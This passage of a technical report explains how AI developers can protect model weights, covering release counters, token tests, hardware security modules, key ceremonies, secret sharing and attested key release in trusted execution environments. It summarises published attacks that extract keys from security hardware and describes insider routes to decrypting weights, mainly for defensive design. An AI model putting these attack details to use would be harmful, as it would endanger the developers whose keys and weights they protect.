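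*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such limits. It is an individual Internet-Draft from September 2026, a type of proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not an adopted standard, and it does not define a token format or a protocol. The draft expires on 10 March 2027 unless its author renews it.

The draft's central principle is that "computation is not authority to release". The model may compute activations or probabilities inside a protected environment, but they stay there until a final check approves their release. Each approval applies to a particular model, type of output and destination, so whoever holds it can't use it to release other data.

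In Das's example, an evaluator may receive 100 detailed responses with log probabilities. A protected counter rises from 99 to 100 with the last permitted response. On the next request, the model may still compute the probabilities, but the checkpoint doesn't release them. Restoring a server backup from when only 20 responses had been released doesn't reset the counter, which is stored where the backup can't overwrite it. If two requests arrive when one response is left, the system reserves that response for one of them before releasing anything.

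Das lets each developer decide what counts as one release, and this decision can make the limit ineffective. If each response contains 500 tokens and a complete list of scores for each token, 100 responses contain 50,000 lists, nearly five times the number needed to recover the last layer of the trillion-weight model. The developer should therefore count lists instead of responses, or return only the few highest scores for each token.

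Per-person limits have a similar weakness. If copying a layer takes 10,000 input-output pairs and each researcher may export 1,000, ten researchers can copy it by pooling their exports. A shared limit for each layer would prevent this, but one busy researcher could then use up the whole team's allowance.

Das acknowledges that the design doesn't stop anyone from training a model on ordinary answers, and that it works only if every way out passes through the checkpoint. A developer might overlook routes such as debugging tools and direct transfers between accelerators. An ordinary software gateway can count releases and refuse requests, but it can't block those routes as reliably as a checkpoint in the accelerator's firmware.

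### Tests an assessor can run

An assessor can test most of these controls without seeing source code. The assessor first sends a valid request and confirms that it succeeds, then changes one thing at a time, because the system may reject a token with two faults for the one that isn't being tested.

| Test | Correct result | Likely fault if the request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Send the evaluator's token to the fleet's gateway (wrong audience) | Refusal | The gateway accepts any genuine token |
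| Sign a fleet token with the evaluators' signing key | Refusal | The service checks the signature but not the key's scope |
| Use the token one minute after it expires | Refusal | The service ignores the expiry time, or its clock is wrong |
| Delete the subcontractor's last caveat and keep the signature | Refusal | The service doesn't recompute the chain |
| Add a caveat with a misspelled name | Refusal | The service skips caveats it can't interpret |
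| Send a bound token from another computer, without the private key | Refusal | The service treats it as a bearer token |
| Ask for version 4 in the settings of a version 3 job | Refusal | The gateway is a confused deputy |
| Send two requests at once when one release is left | One success | The counter allows both requests to use the same allowance |

The Biscuit project publishes sample tokens for some of these tests. The list on Docs.rs, a documentation site for software packages, includes an expired token, one with reordered blocks and one with a different root key.

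The assessor should run the tests against every service that accepts tokens, and again after each change to the login system. Microsoft's mail system, for example, became vulnerable only when it adopted the shared list of keys, four years after the list first appeared.

Long jobs need a separate test, in which the assessor can submit a two-day fine-tuning job an hour before the token expires. If the gateway checks the token only on submission, the job will run for almost two days past the deadline. The developer should decide in advance whether to stop such a job or let it finish. In either case, the gateway should refuse the evaluator's queries to the new model.

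## Keeping the root keys in tamper-resistant hardware

The encrypted checkpoint's security depends on a few secrets, mainly the root key that wraps the version keys and the private keys that sign credentials. A thief who copies the root key can unwrap any wrapped version key they find, even years later, without contacting the developer. A hardware security module (HSM) makes this theft much harder because other systems can use its keys but can't read them.

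### What an HSM does

HSMs came from banking. Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, explain that banks needed to protect the keys behind customers' PINs from their own programmers, who could have read any key stored in an ordinary program. An early device, the IBM 3848, kept its keys in battery-powered memory, and opening the case cut the power and erased them. The memory was too small for all of a bank's keys, so it held three master keys, and the bank stored the rest outside the device, encrypted under one of the three. The AI developer's hierarchy works the same way, with the root key inside the HSM and the wrapped version keys on ordinary disks.

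The developer creates the root key by having the HSM generate 32 random bytes internally, so that no file ever contains a readable copy. The developer then sets rules for the key. *On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) describes the rules in a common programming interface for HSMs and smartcards. A key marked "sensitive" can't leave the device in readable form, and one marked "unextractable" can't leave it even when encrypted. Other settings control whether the key may encrypt, decrypt, sign, wrap or unwrap. The root key should be sensitive and usable only to wrap and unwrap version keys.

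When the key service needs a data key for a server, the HSM does all the unwrapping internally and outputs only the data key, so the decrypted version key stays inside it too.

If the root key exists in only one HSM, a fire or a false alarm from a tamper sensor can make every encrypted checkpoint unreadable. The developer needs a second HSM with the same key, or a backup split into parts that several people have to combine, and has to arrange this before making the key unextractable.

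### Why the HSM doesn't decrypt the weights

The wrapped data keys for the trillion-weight checkpoint take up 40 KiB, while the weights take up about 24 million times as much. An HSM that decrypted 100 megabytes per second would need almost three hours to decrypt the checkpoint for one server, and other servers would have to wait.

Decrypting the weights inside a hardware security module (HSM) would add little security, because the HSM would have to send the readable weights to the accelerators, where a thief in control of the server could copy them. RAND lists hardware-based encryption of stored weights among its controls, but the server's processor can do that with its built-in AES instructions.

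### HSMs, trusted platform modules and fused keys

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component that belongs to one computer. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) notes that almost all modern computers have one, and that its simple design and slow connection to the processor make it unsuitable for large amounts of data. A TPM can hold the private key for a server's credential and sign attestations.

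Some TPMs are separate chips. Intel makes a firmware TPM that runs on a microcontroller in the chipset. Cloud providers offer virtual TPMs, which run in the software that manages their virtual machines. A virtual TPM can protect a key from an attacker who takes over the customer's operating system, but not from the cloud provider.

A manufacturer can also write a key permanently into a processor or accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The chip uses this key to identify itself or to derive other keys.

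| | HSM | TPM | Key fused into a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves | Many servers | One computer | One chip |
| Suitable use | Root keys and credential-signing keys | The private key for one server's credential | The chip's identity |
| Replacing a leaked key | Administrators generate another | The server generates another and registers it | The developer has to replace the chip |
| If the device fails | Every key wrapped under its root key is lost, unless there is a backup | One server has to register again | One chip is lost |

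### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and stores keys. NIST says that it covers a module's design, implementation and operation, including its interfaces, user authentication, physical security and self-tests. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* summarises its four levels, each of which builds on the one below:

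| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, with no physical protection |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and permissions by role |
| 3 | Resistance to tampering, and authentication of each individual |
| 4 | The strictest physical protection |

A certificate applies only to the module that the laboratory tested. According to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the IBM 4758, a successor to the 3848, was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of tamper resistance under an earlier version of the standard. Its certificate covered the hardware and the software that starts and configures it, but developers would have to submit their own applications separately (IBM, 2000). Bond and Anderson found ways to extract keys through IBM's banking application, which ran on top of the certified layers.

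The certificate also doesn't show whom the developer has authorised to use the HSM, or whether its rules for each key make sense. A buyer should check the certificate's date and firmware version too. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, a guide by the HSM maker Entrust.

### The key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted procedure for creating or restoring an important key in front of witnesses, so that nobody can copy or change it alone. For the root key, the developer could proceed as follows:

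1. In a guarded room without a network connection, staff compare the HSM's serial number, seals and firmware version with the supplier's records.
2. Five custodians from different departments each receive a smartcard and choose a PIN.
3. The HSM generates the root key, splits it into five shares and writes one share to each card. It also prints a check value, a few digits that identify the key without revealing it.
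4. Three custodians load their shares into a second HSM. If it prints the same check value, the backup works.
5. The witnesses sign the record, and the custodians lock their cards in separate safes.

Bond and Anderson praise a similar procedure that banks used with copies of the Visa Security Module, an HSM from the 1980s. Three officials stood around the machine while it printed three envelopes, each containing one part of a key and a check value for the whole key. At the receiving bank, the key became active only if the three parts produced that value.

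The IBM 4758 was more flexible, which made it less secure. It had one command for loading the first part of a key and another for adding each later part. Anyone allowed to use the second command could add several parts, so two dishonest people could load a key of their choice even if the bank had divided the job among five. Bond and Anderson conclude that each custodian needs a separate permission, and that the device must count how many different people take part and must check the finished key before anyone can use it.

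### Shamir's secret sharing

If the HSM cut the 32-byte root key into pieces, each custodian would know part of it, and losing one card would make the key unrecoverable. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979, based on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

For a small example, let the secret be 11. The HSM picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and uses all three in the formula

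f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

It calculates f(1) to f(5), divides each result by 17 and keeps the remainder. For example, custodian 2's result is 37, which leaves a remainder of 3.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

Any three custodians can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by fixed public numbers, which depend only on who is present, and adding the results. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

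3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 14 = 11

They are 10, −15 and 6 for custodians 3, 4 and 5. The sum is 140 − 15 + 90 = 215, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

Two custodians together learn nothing about the secret. If custodians 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can work out that the secret equals custodian 3's share minus 3, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. For a real root key, the HSM does the same calculation with numbers of about 256 bits, so each share is about as long as the key.

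If custodian 3 enters 15 instead of 14, the method produces the wrong key, 12, without detecting the error. A dishonest custodian can therefore change the recovered key by a known amount without knowing the key. Bond and Anderson found the same weakness in the 4758, which combined the parts of a key by flipping bits. Comparing the check value with the expected one before the key becomes active catches the change.

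### Other ways to require several people

Shamir's method protects the key while the shares are apart. Once three custodians combine them, the whole key exists on one machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy it. The three could also meet in private and rebuild the key on a laptop, where no HSM would enforce the rules for using it.

A threshold scheme avoids this by letting each party use its share without revealing it, so nobody has to assemble the private key. In the toy RSA example from earlier, the private key is 7 and the number 4 encrypts to 31. Suppose one HSM holds 3 and another holds 4, which add up to 7. The first raises 31 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 25. The second does the same with the power 4 and gets 16. Multiplying the two results gives 400, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and 4 is the original number.

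Both HSMs have to take part in this example, but in other schemes any three of five are enough. If the parties generate their shares jointly, the whole key never exists anywhere. AES has no similar shortcut, so a developer that wanted a threshold root key would probably use a public-key system to wrap the version keys. The decrypted version key would still appear whole on whichever machine combined the results.

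An HSM can also keep the whole key and run certain commands only after three of five administrators approve them with smartcards. This makes it easy to replace an administrator or to record who approved each command. However, an attacker who finds a flaw in the HSM's software may be able to bypass the approval check. That attack wouldn't work against a threshold scheme whose key shares are in separate devices.

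| | Shares that rebuild the key | Threshold scheme | Approvals counted by the HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the whole key exists | Wherever the custodians combine their shares | Nowhere, if the parties generated it jointly | Inside the HSM |
| What three dishonest people can get | The key itself | The key, if they can extract their shares | Any command that three people may approve |
| Best use | Backup | Keys that no single device or supplier should hold | Changes to policy, administrators or firmware |

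The developer will probably want to split its key backup into shares and require a set number of people to approve changes to the HSM. It can't ask three people to approve every data key, because servers restart at all hours and need keys when they do.

### How large the quorum should be

Suppose each of the five custodians has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, by theft, bribery or threats, and that these events are independent. The chance that three or more are compromised is

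10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent

Custodians can also be ill, travelling or unable to find their cards. If each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, fewer than three can attend about 0.86 percent of the time, by the same formula.

| Custodians required, out of five | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 percent | 0.05 percent |
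| 3 | 0.12 percent | 0.86 percent |
| 4 | 0.003 percent | 8.1 percent |

The figures that make requiring three look like a good compromise assume that custodians fail independently, which is doubtful. The custodians may work in the same building, answer to the same executive, and carry smartcards with the same flaw. If there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that compromises all five at once, the total risk rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent, and requiring four custodians would barely reduce it. Several custodians may also be unavailable at the same time, for example during a public holiday. The developer can reduce these risks by choosing custodians in different cities and departments and buying their cards from different manufacturers.

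### Attacks through permitted commands

An HSM has to accept commands from other computers, and a sequence of permitted commands can produce a result its designers meant to prevent. The Visa Security Module, for example, had a command that combined two encrypted parts of a key with XOR. Bond and Anderson point out that a programmer could supply the same part twice, so that the two copies cancelled out and left an all-zero key that the device accepted as genuine. The programmer could then have the device encrypt the bank's PIN key under the zero key, decrypt it on an ordinary computer, and work out any customer's PIN.

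They also extracted the master key from a Prism module, a device used in prepaid electricity systems. The attack needed a few hours' access to the device and relied on the short, 56-bit keys of DES, an older cipher. It reduced the search to about 2^39 attempts, which a home computer of the time could finish in days. The same shortcut against a 256-bit AES key would still leave about 2^239 attempts.

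Clulow found that PKCS #11 allowed a single key to have conflicting uses. If a key can both wrap (encrypt) other keys and decrypt ordinary data, an attacker can wrap a secret key under it and then have the device decrypt the result as ordinary data, which reveals the secret key. Making the secret key unextractable blocks this attack because the device then refuses to wrap it. But Clulow also found two attacks on keys marked sensitive and unextractable, which the standard claims to protect. In both, the attacker has the device derive related keys from the secret key, which makes the secret key much easier to find by trial and error.

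Conflicting key uses are a direct risk to the developer because its hierarchy consists of wrapped keys. If an administrator lets the root key both unwrap keys and decrypt data, anyone who can send commands to the HSM can submit a wrapped version key as data and get it back unencrypted. They can then use it to unwrap all 1,024 data keys without the HSM.

Seven years after Clulow's paper, many devices still had such flaws. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Focardi, 2010) describes Tookan, a program that finds attacks on a device and carries them out automatically. Of the 17 commercial products tested, nine were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions. According to the project's website (secgroup), every tested device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, and some returned the value of a sensitive key on request. Most of the products were USB tokens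 and smartcards, so the results are better evidence about custodians' cards than about data-centre HSMs, although software that simulated one HSM also had the conflicting-use flaw.

The remedy is to disable unneeded commands, forbid conflicting uses of the same key, and authenticate each wrapped key together with its permitted uses. Focardi's team published a secure configuration that needed no new cryptography. The device itself has to enforce these rules. In secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens*, researchers bypassed limits that existed only in the host computer's driver by sending commands directly to the device.

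Updates can bring such problems back. In *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*, Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005) showed that two newly added commands exposed secret keys and PINs. The developer should therefore review an HSM's commands after each update.

### Weak keys, leaks and opened cases

A device can also generate a key that is easy to guess. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw, later known as ROCA, in a software library by the chip maker Infineon. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and the library chose them from a much smaller set than it should have. For a 512-bit key, each prime had 99 bits of randomness instead of about 256.

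An attacker needed only the public key to calculate the private one. For a common 2,048-bit key, this would take about 50 years on average on one processor core, or 18 days on 1,000 cores. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw, including TPMs and products certified under FIPS 140-2. If the bank's machines had such keys, a thief who intercepted data keys encrypted for those machines by the developer could decrypt the data keys without touching the bank's hardware.

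Other devices leak a well-made key while using it. Moghimi and colleagues measured how long TPMs took to sign messages and found that the time depended slightly on a secret number in each signature. They used these differences to recover the private key from Intel's firmware TPM in under two minutes, after about 1,300 signatures, and from an STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000. They also recovered a key over a local network, by timing 45,000 connections to a server that used Intel's TPM. Both products had passed certification, and the tests for the STMicroelectronics chip were supposed to cover timing leaks.

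In 2024, the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that measures electromagnetic signals from Infineon chips as they sign. A few minutes of measurements next to the chip were enough to extract a private key. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 top-level certification evaluations. It affected Infineon's TPMs, the YubiKey 5 (a widely used login device) and, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31724* (2024), the YubiHSM 2 (a small HSM). The equipment cost about €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) says his team at the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks.

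If the developer's administrators approve commands with devices like these, someone who takes one for an evening could clone it and return it. They could then use the clone to approve commands without the administrator's knowledge, provided they also had any PIN the HSM required.

The latest findings concern the cases around HSMs. In August 2025, Entrust reported in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) that testers with physical access had got into its nShield Connect, an appliance that contains an HSM card, through the front USB port. Entrust said they did not reach the card or its keys. In December, INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reported in *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) that an attacker could open several nShield models without leaving evidence by removing the tamper label and screws undamaged. An intact seal at the start of a key ceremony is therefore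 weak evidence that nobody has opened the appliance.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Anderson, 2001 | Permission to send commands | PIN keys; one device's master key | Checks on combined keys; stricter key types |
| Clulow, 2003; Focardi's team, 2010 | A logged-in session | Secret keys | Fewer commands and no conflicting uses |
| ROCA, 2017 | The public key | The RSA private key | Updated software, then new keys |
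| TPM-FAIL, 2019 | Control of the computer, or a network connection to it | The private signing key | New firmware from Intel; a new chip from STMicroelectronics |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | The device itself, for minutes | The private signing key | A different or corrected software library |
| nShield appliance, 2025 | The appliance itself | Access inside the appliance, but no keys, according to Entrust | A software update; a guarded room |

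ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK recovered RSA or elliptic-curve private keys. None of them would directly reveal an AES root key, so they are more dangerous to the keys that sign credentials and approve commands. Certification can also delay a repair. When NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, Infineon had a corrected library, but as far as NinjaLab knew it had not yet passed a new evaluation, so customers who insisted on a certified product would have had to keep the flawed one.

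### Using a key without stealing it

Even a flawless HSM performs any permitted operation for anyone who has valid credentials. Künnemann (2015) notes that an attacker who takes over a server connected to one can use it to encrypt messages with the keys inside. For the developer, the greater concern is an attacker using it to decrypt.

A thief who steals the key service's HSM credential can submit the wrapped data keys for version 3 and get back 1,024 readable data keys, enough to decrypt a stolen copy of the shards. The root key never leaves the HSM, no tamper sensor goes off, and the log records the requests as coming from an authorised service.

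The HSM still reduces the damage from a stolen credential. The thief has to send every request to the HSM, which gives the developer a chance to notice them, and loses access when the developer cancels the credential. A thief who had copied the root key could unwrap next year's version keys too.

A limit on the number of requests low enough to stop the thief would also keep the model offline after a power cut, because a thousand servers restarting together need about a million data keys. It is more practical to limit which versions the credential can open. If the developer has 20 versions and serves users with only one, the HSM can require three approvals before it unwraps a key for any of the other 19, so the stolen credential opens only one version.

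Administrators' credentials need the same protection. Clulow notes that under PKCS #11 a dishonest security officer (the person who manages an HSM's users) could reset a user's PIN and log in as that user. The standard doesn't require a second person to approve the reset, so the developer has to choose an HSM that does.

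## Releasing keys only to machines that prove what they are running

A key service that checks only credentials will release data keys to a thief who has stolen one. Attested key release also requires the machine requesting a key to prove that it is running a program the developer has approved, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If a thief copies an inference server's credential and uses it from his own computer, the service refuses the request because his computer can't produce the proof. He could still get the keys by stealing the credential that the key service uses to log in to its HSM, since that bypasses the service's checks.

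### One launch, step by step

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, the cloud provider owns the server and runs ordinary programs on it that start the enclave and pass messages in and out through a single channel. The enclave's own program is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models. Because the loader's code is not secret, the developer can't hide a key or password in it, so the enclave starts without any secrets.

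For version 3 of the trillion-weight model, a launch could go as follows:

1. The provider's software starts the enclave, and the hardware hashes the program and its settings. The resulting measurement begins 9f3c.
2. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves its memory.
3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service through the provider's software.
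4. It sends the 1,024 wrapped data keys and an attestation, in which the hardware signs both the measurement and the temporary public key.
5. The key service verifies the signature and compares the attestation with its release policy.
6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data keys, encrypts them with the temporary public key and sends them back.
7. The enclave decrypts the data keys with its private key, fetches the encrypted shards from storage and decrypts them.

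The provider's software carries every message, but it never sees a readable data key or a readable weight.

### Which check stops which attack

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary program claims to be running in an enclave | The hardware's signature, which the program can't produce |
| Someone starts an altered program in a real enclave | The measurement, which differs from the one in the policy |
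| Someone starts the approved program in debug mode | A policy that rejects debug mode |
| The provider's software replaces the enclave's public key with its own | The hardware's signature, which covers the public key |
| An attacker sends an old attestation again | The temporary key pair and, ideally, a fresh random number |

All of these checks fail if an attacker can forge the hardware's signature, which is a greater danger when someone else owns the machine.

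Debug mode lets an operator inspect a program's memory while it runs, even if the program is the one the developer approved, so the key service has to check the mode as well as the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can decrypt the weights in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. Accelerators have similar modes. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a developer mode that keeps the encryption on but unlocks performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing. A release policy for real weights should reject that mode too.

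In a replay attack, an attacker might record an attestation on Monday and send it again on Friday. The key service encrypts its reply with Monday's public key, and the matching private key was lost when Monday's enclave shut down, so the attacker can't read the reply. But if he had extracted the private key through a bug while the enclave was running, he could keep obtaining data keys long after the developer fixed the bug.

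The service can prevent this by sending a random number, or nonce, at the start of each launch and requiring the hardware to include it in the signed attestation. Monday's attestation then fails on Friday because it contains the wrong number. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's published steps don't include a nonce, so a developer who follows them should probably add one.

### Getting the weights to the accelerator

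The launch described so far protects the weights in the server's main processor memory, but the accelerator does most of the arithmetic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to an accelerator that has its own TEE.

In the first arrangement, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. It produces its own attestation, receives the data keys and reads the encrypted shards. The main processor only passes on ciphertext, so it doesn't need a TEE. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues specifies this arrangement, which leaves fewer places to attack because a flaw in the main processor or its operating system doesn't expose the weights.

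In the second, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to the accelerator. Nvidia's current accelerators work this way. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the Nvidia driver and the accelerator first agree on a temporary key. The driver runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole operating system. The driver encrypts data with AES-GCM and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the rest of the server can also read. The accelerator fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Each side counts the messages and uses its own count in the decryption, so a repeated message fails authentication.

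The key service therefore needs evidence about both chips, or an attacker could pair a genuine processor TEE with an accelerator whose protection is off. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the company's service for checking the combined evidence against a list of known-good values. A developer that uses this service has to trust it as well as Nvidia's chips.

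Published accounts disagree about whether the accelerator's own memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights stay encrypted there. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), citing an earlier study of the architecture, states that the hardware blocks outside access but doesn't encrypt the memory. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can physically reach the memory chips.

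When an accelerator has no TEE, the hardware or the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can allow only the processor's enclave to use it. Data then travels between the enclave and the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design for such hardware. A small loader runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the inference software as a "virtual accelerator". It decrypts the weights and accepts only programs that the company's build server has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed them. Most of the inference software stays outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk.

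Anthropic called this early research and acknowledged that it would still rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. So the design would protect the weights from a compromised inference program, but not from a bribed employee of the provider who controls the hypervisor.

### Links between accelerators

The accelerators that run a large model constantly exchange activations, which can reveal the weights, so the links between accelerators need protection too. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover these links.

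Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on Nvidia's B200 accelerator, so the 1 TB checkpoint needs at least six. Nvidia's systems assign confidential accelerators in groups of one, two, four or eight, so the developer would use all eight in a server. The eight accelerators communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between accelerators.

| Nvidia system | Accelerators in one protected group | NVLink traffic |
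|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200), Protected PCIe mode | All eight in a server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | One, two, four or eight in a server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | All 72 in a rack | Encrypted, according to launch coverage |

Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper to improve performance. One customer gets all eight accelerators and the switches between them, which keeps other customers' software off the links. But anyone who manages to tap the links can still read the data on them.

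Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but they need the right software. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight accelerators. A reply said a later release would enable it, and the user eventually reported that it worked with version 590 of the driver.

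The evidence for Rubin is thinner. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale TEE, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* says the system encrypts every connection in the rack. Neither is an independent test. For older Grace Blackwell racks, Nvidia announced a different option, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, notes that customers who use it must build and harden the server's operating system and all its other software themselves.

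On Nvidia's B300 servers, a program called Fabric Manager decides which accelerators can communicate. The provider runs it outside the customer's TEE. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify its own virtual machine and accelerators, but not Fabric Manager, its settings or the routing tables in the switches. Even with encrypted links, the developer has to trust the provider for those.

When servers exchange data, their network cards can normally copy it directly to and from accelerators, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this. The data has to pass through both servers' main processors instead. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much slower that is. A newer standard, TDISP, would let accelerators and network cards join the processor's TEE directly, without bounce buffers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers confidential AI services, wrote in June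 that TDISP still needed support in other software, such as the Linux kernel.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that checks attestations and releases keys.

| Where the key service runs | Who can get around its policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| With the cloud provider, in the developer's account | The provider, or anyone who takes over the account | Trusting the provider and the account |
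| On a machine the developer owns | The developer's own administrators | Building a secure service that checks attestations correctly |
| Inside the enclave | Whoever can approve a new version of the enclave's program | The same engineering, and keeping the key when the enclave stops |

The first option is the most convenient, because some providers' key services can already check attestations from their own enclaves. But the provider then stores the encrypted weights and controls the system that can decrypt them. A developer that uses enclaves because it doesn't trust the provider would still have to trust it with the keys.

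The second option separates the keys from the ciphertext. The developer has to build or buy a key service, protect its keys, and connect it to the enclaves over a network that attackers may reach. Checking attestations is also easy to get wrong. If the service doesn't verify an attestation's signature properly, an attacker can substitute a malicious enclave and receive the keys.

The third option removes the outside connection, and the key never leaves the TEE. However, the developer still has to build the service, and some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key.

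### Anyone who can edit the policy can decrypt the weights

Suppose the policy allows the service to release version 3's data keys to a program whose measurement begins 9f3c, with debug mode off. A dishonest administrator writes a short program that prints any key it receives. Its measurement begins 41b0. He adds 41b0 to the policy, starts his program in a genuine enclave and requests the keys. The hardware correctly attests that his program is running, and the service releases the keys, as its policy now allows. He uses them to decrypt a copy of the shards.

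He could also delete the attestation requirement and request the keys from his laptop. In either case the encryption and the TEE work as designed, because attestation only proves which program is running, and the policy sets which programs are acceptable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat permission to edit the policy as the ability to decrypt the weights. The developer should protect that permission as carefully as the root key.

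Running the key service on the developer's own machine stops an attacker who has taken over the developer's cloud account from making a malicious policy edit. But the machine has administrators too, and one of them could make the same edit, so the claim that this setup eliminates the risk seems too strong.

Requiring more than one person to make a policy change helps more. The key service should also raise an alarm whenever the policy changes, because requests made under the new policy will look normal in its logs. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. This suits a research model that a few people load once a week, but not an inference fleet whose servers restart at all hours.

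Anthropic is also exploring systems in which other parties check the enclave's code and run their own key servers. For example, the developer could split each data key into two random-looking halves that produce the key when combined with XOR, and give one half to an outside organisation's key server. An enclave would have to satisfy both servers' policies to get the key. An administrator who edited one policy would get only one half, 32 bytes that reveal nothing about the key. But if either server were down, no enclave could load the model.

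### Why SL4 and SL5 point to keys inside the TEE

For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for weights encrypted under a key that the TEE generates and stores confidentially. It also calls for protection against physical attacks and for code that the developer specifies in advance, audits and signs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires the third option, a key service inside the enclave.

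This is because an attacker at these levels, such as a state agency, may be able to take over the cloud provider, recruit one of the developer's administrators or break into the developer's key server. Under the first two options, any of these attacks could yield the key without an attack on the TEE. On a strict reading, even a good HSM outside the enclave would fall short, because anyone who controls access to it can have it unwrap the data keys.

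When the key service is part of the enclave's program, its rules can be part of the code that the hardware measures. Nobody can then edit the rules while the enclave is running. But developers need to update their software, and a new version has a different measurement. If the old enclave passes its keys to any new version signed by the developer, whoever controls the signing key can write a version that leaks the weights. That person has the same power as someone who can edit the policy. This arrangement is still an improvement if several people have to review and sign each version.

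The other danger is losing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an enclave without permanent storage could keep the key in its encrypted memory and run continuously. The key would disappear if the enclave stopped. A developer could run several such enclaves in different cities, each holding a copy of the key, but if they all failed at the same time, the developer would lose the model unless it had another protected copy. RAND's SL5 measures make that loss harder to avoid because they rule out a back-up route for recovering keys.

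### What audits and reproducible builds add

A valid attestation doesn't rule out bugs. Suppose program 9f3c has a bug that sends part of its memory to a user whose prompt contains a certain sequence of characters. The key service still releases the data keys, and an attacker who knows about the bug can extract weights. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which describes a similar key-release system, lists flaws in the application among the risks it doesn't cover.

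Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. This avoids slowing down each prompt, but an attacker who takes over the program later can read the data keys in its memory.

Before approving a measurement, the developer should have someone audit the source code. The auditors trace every route by which weights could leave the enclave, including logs, error messages and network connections. They must also consider how the program handles hostile input. For example, the provider's software can send false replies when the enclave looks up an internet address, and a bug in the code that reads those replies could let an attacker in.

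Audits are easier when the program is small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. A confidential virtual machine that contains Linux, Python and a complete inference framework has far more code to check, and much of it changes every few weeks. Each update changes the measurement, so the developer has to review the new version, add its measurement to the policy and remove the old one. If the old measurement stayed in the policy, an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw and use it to request keys.

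But an audit covers the source code, while the hardware measures the compiled program. Suppose an attacker takes over the developer's build server and adds a few lines that copy weights to the network. The auditors have approved source code without those lines, but the build server produces a program that includes them. The program's measurement begins 41b0, and the developer puts that measurement in the policy, so the attestations will all be valid.

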